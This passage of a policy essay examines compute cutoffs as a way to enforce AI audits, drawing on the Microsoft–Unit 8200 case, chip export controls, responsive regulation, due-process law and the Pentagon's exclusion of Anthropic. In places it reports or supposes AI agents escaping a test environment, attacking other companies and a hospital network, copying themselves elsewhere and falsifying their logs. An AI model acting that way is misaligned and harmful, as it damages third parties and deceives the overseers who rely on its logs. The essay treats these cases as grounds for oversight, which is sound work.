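The Microsoft case looks more like enforcement after an audit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms forbid such use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

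Microsoft disabled only some of the services it supplied to the ministry, and it continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had followed the rules, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

But Microsoft acted too late to stop the data from being moved. Unit 8200 appears to have transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the Guardian's article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

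Accounts differ on how much the cutoff hurt Unit 8200. All Israel News cites a radio journalist who said the unit had prepared for it and was still operating. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, an opinion piece, argued that the unit had no easy alternative and that switching could take months. No public evidence shows that the surveillance stopped.

A frontier developer could move its most valuable files, the model weights, much faster. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte and would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with about 74 days for 8,000 terabytes. A provider that announced an investigation before blocking large transfers could easily lose control of the weights. The developer would still need chips to run them, so a cutoff could slow it down even after it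 had moved the weights.

The case also shows how much a provider depends on other people's evidence. To protect its customer's privacy, Microsoft examined only its own business records. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. An auditor inside a frontier developer could likewise give providers information they cannot access themselves.

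Unlike a frontier developer, Unit 8200 is part of a state, mainly needed storage, and had no paying customers to lose. Covington was investigating the use of Microsoft's services rather than auditing the unit. The best-documented changes in conduct were at Microsoft, which tightened its reviews of national-security contracts and gave employees an anonymous way to report misuse.

### US controls on chips for China

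Export controls on AI chips are a more closely related case. Since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The controls show how developers cope when chips are scarce. They provide little evidence about whether the threat of losing chips makes a developer more careful, because Chinese companies cannot regain access by improving their safety practices.

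Chinese developers found several ways to keep getting AI chips after US export limits took effect. Nvidia sold them slower chips that complied with the limits, until the United States tightened the rules in 2023. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these slower chips. Smugglers also supplied chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

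Chinese developers that could not buy a chip could also often rent remote access to the same chip in another country. On 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls, the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

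The new rule still works by controlling hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a large data centre serving companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. "Large" means roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

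If officials refuse those licences, Chinese developers could lose computing power they already rent. This would be the nearest any government has yet come to legally revoking developers' access to compute. But the rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so passing a strict safety audit would not exempt a Chinese developer.

US export controls on chips have caused real difficulty for Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have also given China more reason to make its own chips, which the United States cannot control in the same way.

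Other companies paid part of the cost. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the United States stopped sales of its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. About three months later the government agreed to let sales resume. The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. Dechert warns that licensing delays could hurt data-centre projects and their lenders.

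An American developer that lost access at home might find it harder to adapt than Chinese companies have, because its own government would be enforcing the order. The developer would also have less time to adapt if the order covered chips it was already using, whereas the export controls mostly stopped new purchases.

### What happens when one of three providers acts?

The imaginary developer from the earlier examples uses 100,000 chips: 60,000 for training, 30,000 for customers and 10,000 for tests. Suppose it rents 50,000 from Provider A, 30,000 from Provider B and 20,000 from Provider C. Its next model still needs six months of training at full speed when Provider B cuts it off.

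The developer still has 70,000 chips. It would probably protect its income first by keeping 30,000 chips for customers, who would then lose nothing. If it also continues its tests, 30,000 chips remain for training, half the usual number. Each month of shortage therefore delays the next model by about two weeks. The model would be about two weeks late if the developer can rent replacements after one month, and about three months late if replacements take six months.

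If all three providers act together, training and customer service both stop.

| What happens | Shortage lasts | Delay to next model | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider B cuts off its 30,000 chips | 1 month | 2 weeks | None |
| Provider B cuts off its 30,000 chips | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| All three providers cut off their chips | 1 month | 1 month | No service for 1 month |
| All three providers cut off their chips | 6 months | 6 months | No service for 6 months |
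| Cloud companies refuse service, but the developer owns all 100,000 chips | No shortage | None | None |
| The owner obeys an order to shut down all its chips | 1 month | 1 month | No service for 1 month |
| The owner obeys an order to shut down all its chips | 6 months | 6 months | No service for 6 months |

These figures assume that the developer can move work freely between providers, but a large training run usually needs its chips close together. If Provider B hosted the main run, the developer might have to stop training until it had rebuilt the system elsewhere. Replacing 100,000 chips would also take longer than replacing 30,000, and an order that covered every provider would leave no lawful replacement.

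Provider B cannot stop the dangerous activity alone, because the developer can move its tests to Provider A's chips and slow its training instead. Parler's users similarly moved to other sites, which is why Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several platforms at once.

A general cutoff can even reward a developer for doing less safety work. If the 10,000 test chips were running useful safety tests, the developer could stop those tests and use the chips for training. During a six-month shortage, this would reduce the delay from three months to two.

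### When the developer owns its data centres

If the developer owns all its chips, Providers A, B and C have nothing to switch off, but a government could still block sales of new chips. Suppose the developer had planned to grow from 100,000 chips to 200,000 within a year. Without new chips, it would end the year with half the computing power it wanted, but it would have no immediate reason to stop its tests.

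As the table shows, a shutdown order would stop everything if the developer obeyed it. But the developer might rent chips elsewhere while its own were idle, so the order would have to cover rented chips too.

If only cloud companies can cut developers off, the threat may also encourage developers to buy their own chips. When Parler returned, its interim chief executive said its new platform was "not reliant on so-called 'Big Tech'". A frontier developer with enough money could likewise build its own data centres to avoid depending on cloud providers. Smaller developers could not afford to, so the sanction would mainly affect them.

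### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A month without service would cost the imaginary developer about $1.7 billion of its $20 billion annual revenue, far more than any fine in the American state laws. But if the developer would gain $50 million by breaking a rule, the threat of such a cutoff deters it only if it believes there is at least a 3% chance that officials will impose one.

A developer might reasonably put the chance of a cutoff lower. A popular AI service can have hundreds of millions of users, including hospitals and government offices. If officials cut off access, they would face complaints from users within hours, but nobody would see the disaster they had prevented.

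Prosecutors faced a similar problem with large accounting firms. In March 2002 they indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest, for obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron. Clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but that was too late to save the firm.

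Later that year KPMG, one of only four large accounting firms left, admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes with fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors charged individuals but agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

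Andersen's collapse made it harder to use the same penalty again. Cutting off one of the few frontier developers could have a similar effect, because its customers would move to the others and make each of them harder to shut down.

Prosecutors may have been too cautious, though. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied federal convictions of companies between 2001 and 2010 and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction. Andersen was unusual because an auditor's business depends on its reputation. Officials may likewise overestimate how fragile an AI developer is, especially if they would stop only its training. But a complete cutoff would stop its service even if its customers wanted to stay.

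### Starting with milder sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way around this problem in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, regulators persuade companies to comply, which is enough in most cases. If a company refuses, regulators move up to warnings, then fines, then suspending its licence, and at the top, revoking it. When the company cooperates, they move back down.

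A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will seldom use it, and companies know this. If the regulator also has several milder sanctions, it can credibly threaten to punish small violations. The severe sanction still matters because companies know that resisting the milder ones could lead to it.

Suppose the imaginary developer refuses to show its auditor important logs, but nobody is in immediate danger. A regulator could respond in steps:

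1. It gives the developer ten days to provide the logs in a secure room.
2. It publishes the refusal and seeks a fine.
3. It tells every compute provider not to rent the developer any more chips.
4. It orders a stop to training of the next model.
5. As a last resort, it restricts service to existing customers, with exceptions for essential users.

Customers keep their current service until the last step. The order against new chips is also easy to impose, so the developer has good reason to expect it. Stopping training would hurt the developer more, because leaving the training chips idle for 30 days would waste about $86 million in rent, not counting the cost of a later launch.

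Amazon's warnings to Parler were also a first step, but almost nothing came between them and complete removal. If Amazon had first refused to provide extra servers, Parler might have taken the later threat more seriously. This is speculation, and Parler may have resisted anyway because its business depended partly on having few rules.

In a second trial in Gujarat, which Duflo and her colleagues published in 2018, inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of factories about twice as often as usual, but compliance improved only slightly. The researchers suggest this was because the extra visits found few extreme polluters, the plants most likely to face heavy penalties. More frequent AI audits might have an equally small effect if developers expect no penalty for ordinary failings.

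Under graduated sanctions, a developer about to launch a model could treat each early step as extra time before it has to comply. Fixed deadlines would help, with the next sanction following automatically unless an official explained why it should not. Developers also need to know what would trigger a sanction. The June order to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so other developers could have learned little from it about what to avoid.

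In an emergency, a regulator should be able to skip the milder steps.

### The case for keeping a last resort

Suppose AI agents are attacking other companies from inside a developer's test system, and the developer refuses to shut the system down. Switching off the machines could stop the attack faster than any milder remedy, and in time, at least if the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere. The milder remedies would all take too long. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that a compute provider could disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

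In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its own tests once it understood what was happening. Another company might continue because it disagreed about the danger or was close to a launch. The power to cut off access would be valuable even if officials needed it only once in twenty years, because a developer could cause far more harm than it could pay for afterwards.

Providers that have the power to cut off access before they need it also have time to prepare. Without preparation, they can easily cut off the wrong customer. In *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, Hale (2026) reports that Railway, a cloud platform, blamed a major outage on Google incorrectly suspending its account.

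Developers could try to avoid being cut off by moving abroad, but moving tens of thousands of chips takes time, so they could not easily do it during an emergency.

The argument is strongest for a narrow power to stop the 10,000 test chips. Officials could use this power without interrupting service to any customer, so developers would have reason to expect officials to use it. The argument is much weaker for a power to shut down a whole company, which would add little protection in this case and do far more damage if officials were wrong.

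## Is it legitimate to cut off access?

A cutoff can stop a danger and still be illegitimate. Officials might lack the legal power to order it, rely on a mistake that the developer could have corrected, or use a safety complaint to punish a critic. Seven questions help to tell a fair cutoff from an unfair one:

- Does a law or contract give the decision-maker this power?
- Is the decision-maker impartial, with nothing to gain from the outcome?
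- Does the developer hear about the complaint and get a chance to answer it?
- Does it get reasons specific enough to dispute?
- Is the measure proportionate, meaning that it can stop the harm and nothing milder would?
- Can an independent body review the decision soon enough to matter?
- Do people who did nothing wrong keep the services they depend on, as far as possible?

The table applies these tests to three ways of cutting off a developer's computing power or customers.

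| Test | Court order | Regulator's emergency order | Provider acting under its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Good, if the developer broke a law the court can enforce | Needs a statute, which mostly does not exist yet for compute | The contract, which is usually secret |
| Impartiality | Good | Weaker, because one agency may investigate and decide | Poor, if the provider invests in the developer or competes with it |
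| Notice and hearing | Normally beforehand | Afterwards, ideally within days | Whatever the contract promises |
| Reasons | Written and usually public | Written, if the statute requires it | Often brief and private |
| Proportionality | The judge should fit the order to the violation | Depends on the statute | No general duty |
| Review | Appeal to a higher court | A court, after any internal review | A lawsuit or arbitration over the contract |
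| Innocent users | The judge can weigh the public interest | Depends on planning | No duty beyond the provider's contracts |

A court order is the most legitimate way to cut off access, and it can be quick. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if there is no time, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days. But the judge would still have to rely on technical claims that nobody had yet challenged.

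Cutting off access is least legitimate when a provider acts alone. The U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process restricts governments, not private companies, so a developer that loses its cloud service can usually challenge the decision only as a breach of contract.

### When can the hearing come afterwards?

American courts usually answer this with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man who lost his disability benefits. He could respond in writing beforehand and get a full hearing later, and the Court decided that this was enough. It weighed three factors:

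1. what the person stands to lose
2. how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
3. the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards

Suppose a regulator wants to stop the imaginary developer's 10,000 test chips because AI agents are escaping and attacking other companies. The developer would lose a few days of testing, the victims' records support the finding, and a delay could let the agents do more damage. All three factors favour acting before a hearing. Now suppose the regulator wants to close the whole company because it thinks the safety team is too small. The developer would lose about $55 million in revenue a day, the judgment is easy to get wrong, and waiting two weeks for a hearing would probably do the public little harm.

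The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to coal mines in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Congress had required federal inspectors to halt mining immediately if a violation endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators objected that they got no hearing first. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes, but it upheld the power because the statute set specific criteria, operators could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and courts could review the result.

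An AI regulator would need equally specific criteria, and its evidence may be less reliable. A mine inspector can look at a cracked dam, but an AI inspector may have only logs, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs. That is a reason to check the logs against an independent source, such as the victim's records, before stopping any large operation.

European law strikes a similar balance. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to see their file, to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them, and to get reasons for its decision. Article 47 gives them the right to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal.

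EU courts allow authorities to act without notice when a warning would defeat the purpose. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the Court of Justice accepted that officials could freeze a terrorism suspect's money without telling him first, since he might otherwise move it. But it annulled the freeze on Kadi's money because nobody had told him the evidence against him, even afterwards. A developer can copy its model weights in minutes, so the same reasoning could justify blocking large transfers before telling the developer why.

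### The price of waiting

The argument for cutting off access before a hearing is that waiting could do more damage than a wrongful cutoff. If a hearing takes five days and each chip costs $2 an hour, wrongly stopping 10,000 test chips until it ends wastes $2.4 million. If the agents could cause $1 billion of damage in the meantime, stopping them is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 0.24%.

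Stopping the whole company for five days would cost it about $274 million in revenue, which raises the threshold to 27% even before counting the harm to customers.

The case for cutting off access is even stronger when the harm would be irreversible, because a government can compensate a developer for five idle days, but nobody can undo a death or retrieve stolen medical records. The EU's AI Act normally gives a developer ten working days to respond, and the Hugging Face attack was over sooner than that, so the Act's exception for urgent cases is necessary. However, a cutoff can also be irreversible, as Arthur Andersen's collapse showed, so an emergency order should expire within days unless someone other than the official who issued it extends it.

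### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

In early 2026, the U.S. government excluded Anthropic from federal work without any independent finding that its models were unsafe. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 and in autumn 2025 asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

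The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this chronology:

- **24 February:** Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the military.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
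- **2 March:** Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on the risk it posed.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation, which Anthropic received the next day.
- **4 March:** Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done more damage than the loss of government work. Amazon and Google both hold Pentagon cloud contracts and rent computing power to Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic, and could have cut off Anthropic's access to chips even though it did not mention them. A government lawyer later told the court that contractors would not lose their Pentagon work for using Anthropic in their other work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's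 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Using the *Mathews* factors, she found that Anthropic had a lot to lose and that a chance to respond would have exposed a basic mistake. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this to a deployed model.

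The decision also failed on impartiality and proportionality. The Department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no analysis of any. The Department could obviously have stopped using Claude and found another supplier, which Lin (2026) left it free to do when she temporarily blocked the measures in March.

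The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different statute.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law in Judge Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. This definition is worrying for safety auditing because an auditor may praise the same refusals that let the Pentagon exclude the developer.

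MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a majority of the judges held that the Department had met its duty by promptly telling Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and letting the company contest both. The majority also held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

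The Department had a real concern, because a commander needs to know whether a system will refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. But this is a reason to buy a different system, not to interfere with Anthropic's unrelated business.

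An independent technical assessment before the exclusion could have established whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model and how often Claude refused military tasks. The appeals court counted past refusals to government users against Anthropic. Judge Lin examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An assessor could have tested the military version directly. But no assessor could decide whether the military should accept limits on its use of AI, because that is a political choice.

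Court review also came late. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They ruled on the designation 206 days after Hegseth signed it, a wait that a smaller company might not have survived. The Department had told its staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and that deadline passed more than three weeks before the ruling.

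On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act remains in force.

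The case is only a partial guide to enforcement after an audit, because a customer choosing a supplier has more freedom than a regulator punishing a company. But the appeals court's ruling means American officials can sometimes exclude a developer first and hear its side afterwards, without any independent finding. If legislators want a stronger safeguard for compute cutoffs, they will have to write it into the law.

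### Cloud companies with something to gain

A large compute provider may be a developer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already examining such relationships. The Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships with AI developers could give cloud companies rights over some of the developers' decisions, a share of the developers' revenue and access to sensitive information.

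Suppose Provider A rents the imaginary developer 50,000 chips at $2 an hour, which brings in $876 million a year. If Provider A also sells a rival model and could win a tenth of the developer's $20 billion in annual sales, it would gain $2 billion a year in sales from a cutoff and lose $876 million in rent. Now suppose Provider A has no rival model but owns a tenth of the developer, whose total value is $300 billion. If a cutoff reduced that value by 10%, Provider A would lose $3 billion on its shares as well as the rent. The same audit finding could therefore lead one provider to act too quickly and another to ignore it.

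Heim and colleagues expect oversight through compute providers to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only a few very large customers. That reasoning is sound for record-keeping but less reassuring for enforcement, since those customers may be the provider's main rivals. A provider should at least disclose its investments and competing products to the regulator, and staff who sell its AI models should have no part in a decision to cut off a developer.

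### When officials lean on private companies

Officials may also try to avoid the duties that come with a formal order by getting a private company to impose the punishment. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA), an American gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing banks and insurers to drop it after a 2018 school shooting. It alleged that she had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups.

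In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten private companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. The ruling did not guarantee the NRA a remedy. In 2025 an appeals court decided that Vullo was immune from the claim.

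The case concerned speech, so it would not prevent a regulator from showing a cloud company evidence that a customer's AI agents were attacking a hospital. It would be different if the regulator hinted that the cloud company's next merger could run into trouble unless the company dropped a developer that had criticised the government. If both conversations happen by phone, outsiders may be unable to tell them apart. A regulator that wants a cutoff should therefore make its request in writing and give the developer a copy as soon as it is safe, so that the developer can challenge the regulator as well as the cloud company.

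### Switches in other countries

Most companies that can cut off a frontier developer or its customers are American, and people elsewhere have little say over them. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market. The American directive that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 barred every foreign national from using the model. A hospital in Lyon that lost access would have had no obvious way to object, because American courts generally do not grant due process rights to foreigners with no substantial ties to the country.

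A disputed case from 2025 made many Europeans worry about this dependence. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, whom the United States had sanctioned. Some people concluded that Microsoft had cut off the whole court, but its president, Brad Smith, denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft did confirm that Khan had lost access to its services after it held discussions with the court.

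The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that one official lost his email while the court kept its service. It does not show whether Microsoft or the court decided to cut him off. The court still seems to have taken the risk seriously, since the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

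A clearer example comes from India. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An Indian company had lost access because an American supplier acted on a European decision, and it helped that the company could sue at home.

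Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of compute providers will last only if it addresses the concerns of governments outside the United States. A country that fears a cutoff may build its own data centres or turn to open-weight models. To reduce that fear, a country that could order a cutoff could promise to warn affected governments, exempt their essential services and let foreign customers contest the order in its courts. In an emergency, the warning might have to come after the cutoff. These promises would bind a future government only if legislators put them into law, and other countries may reasonably doubt that even a law would hold during a war.

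### Should auditors or providers decide the punishment?

An auditor with the power to shut down a company would probably learn less, because employees speak more freely to someone who writes a report than to someone who can immediately end their jobs. The auditor would also be judging its own finding, and a dishonest auditor could demand a larger fee by threatening a shutdown.

American law already limits such private power. FINRA is a private body that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled at an early stage of a case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business before any government official had reviewed the case. A law that let auditors or cloud companies cut off developers without prior government review might face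 the same objection.

Providers still need some freedom to act on their own. If a customer's machines are attacking others, the provider may see it before any regulator does, and waiting for permission would be reckless. The provider could disconnect those machines at once and tell the regulator, which would have, say, 72 hours to confirm or reverse the disconnection. This would let the provider contain a danger without deciding the developer's punishment.

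### Escaping agents and a late document

Suppose an auditor working inside the imaginary developer discovers that AI agents have left a test environment and are breaking into a hospital's network. The hospital confirms the attack. The developer's managers refuse to stop the test because they think the agents will soon finish.

A regulator with emergency powers under a statute could order the cloud company to disconnect the 10,000 test chips that morning. The order should describe the attack, preserve the logs and leave the developer's other 90,000 chips running, so that no customer loses service. The developer could ask for temporary relief immediately and get an answer from a different official by Saturday, as in the mining law, and a judge could then review the order. A cutoff on these terms would pass the tests. Without such a statute, the regulator would have to ask a judge for a restraining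 order or rely on the cloud company's contract.

Now suppose the developer is 20 days late in publishing the summary of its annual audit. Nobody is in danger, so the regulator has time to send a notice and hear the developer's explanation. The website may have failed, or the regulator may have counted from the wrong date. If the developer has no good excuse, an order to publish and a fine would be enough. Cutting off its access to chips would be disproportionate, even if a badly written statute allowed it, and would hurt customers over a failing that a few hours' work could fix.

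Withholding a document can hide a danger. If the developer were withholding the only log that could show whether its agents had escaped, the regulator could order it to hand over the log within hours and pause that test if it refused. The regulator would need other evidence that an escape was likely, because otherwise it could treat any late form as an emergency.
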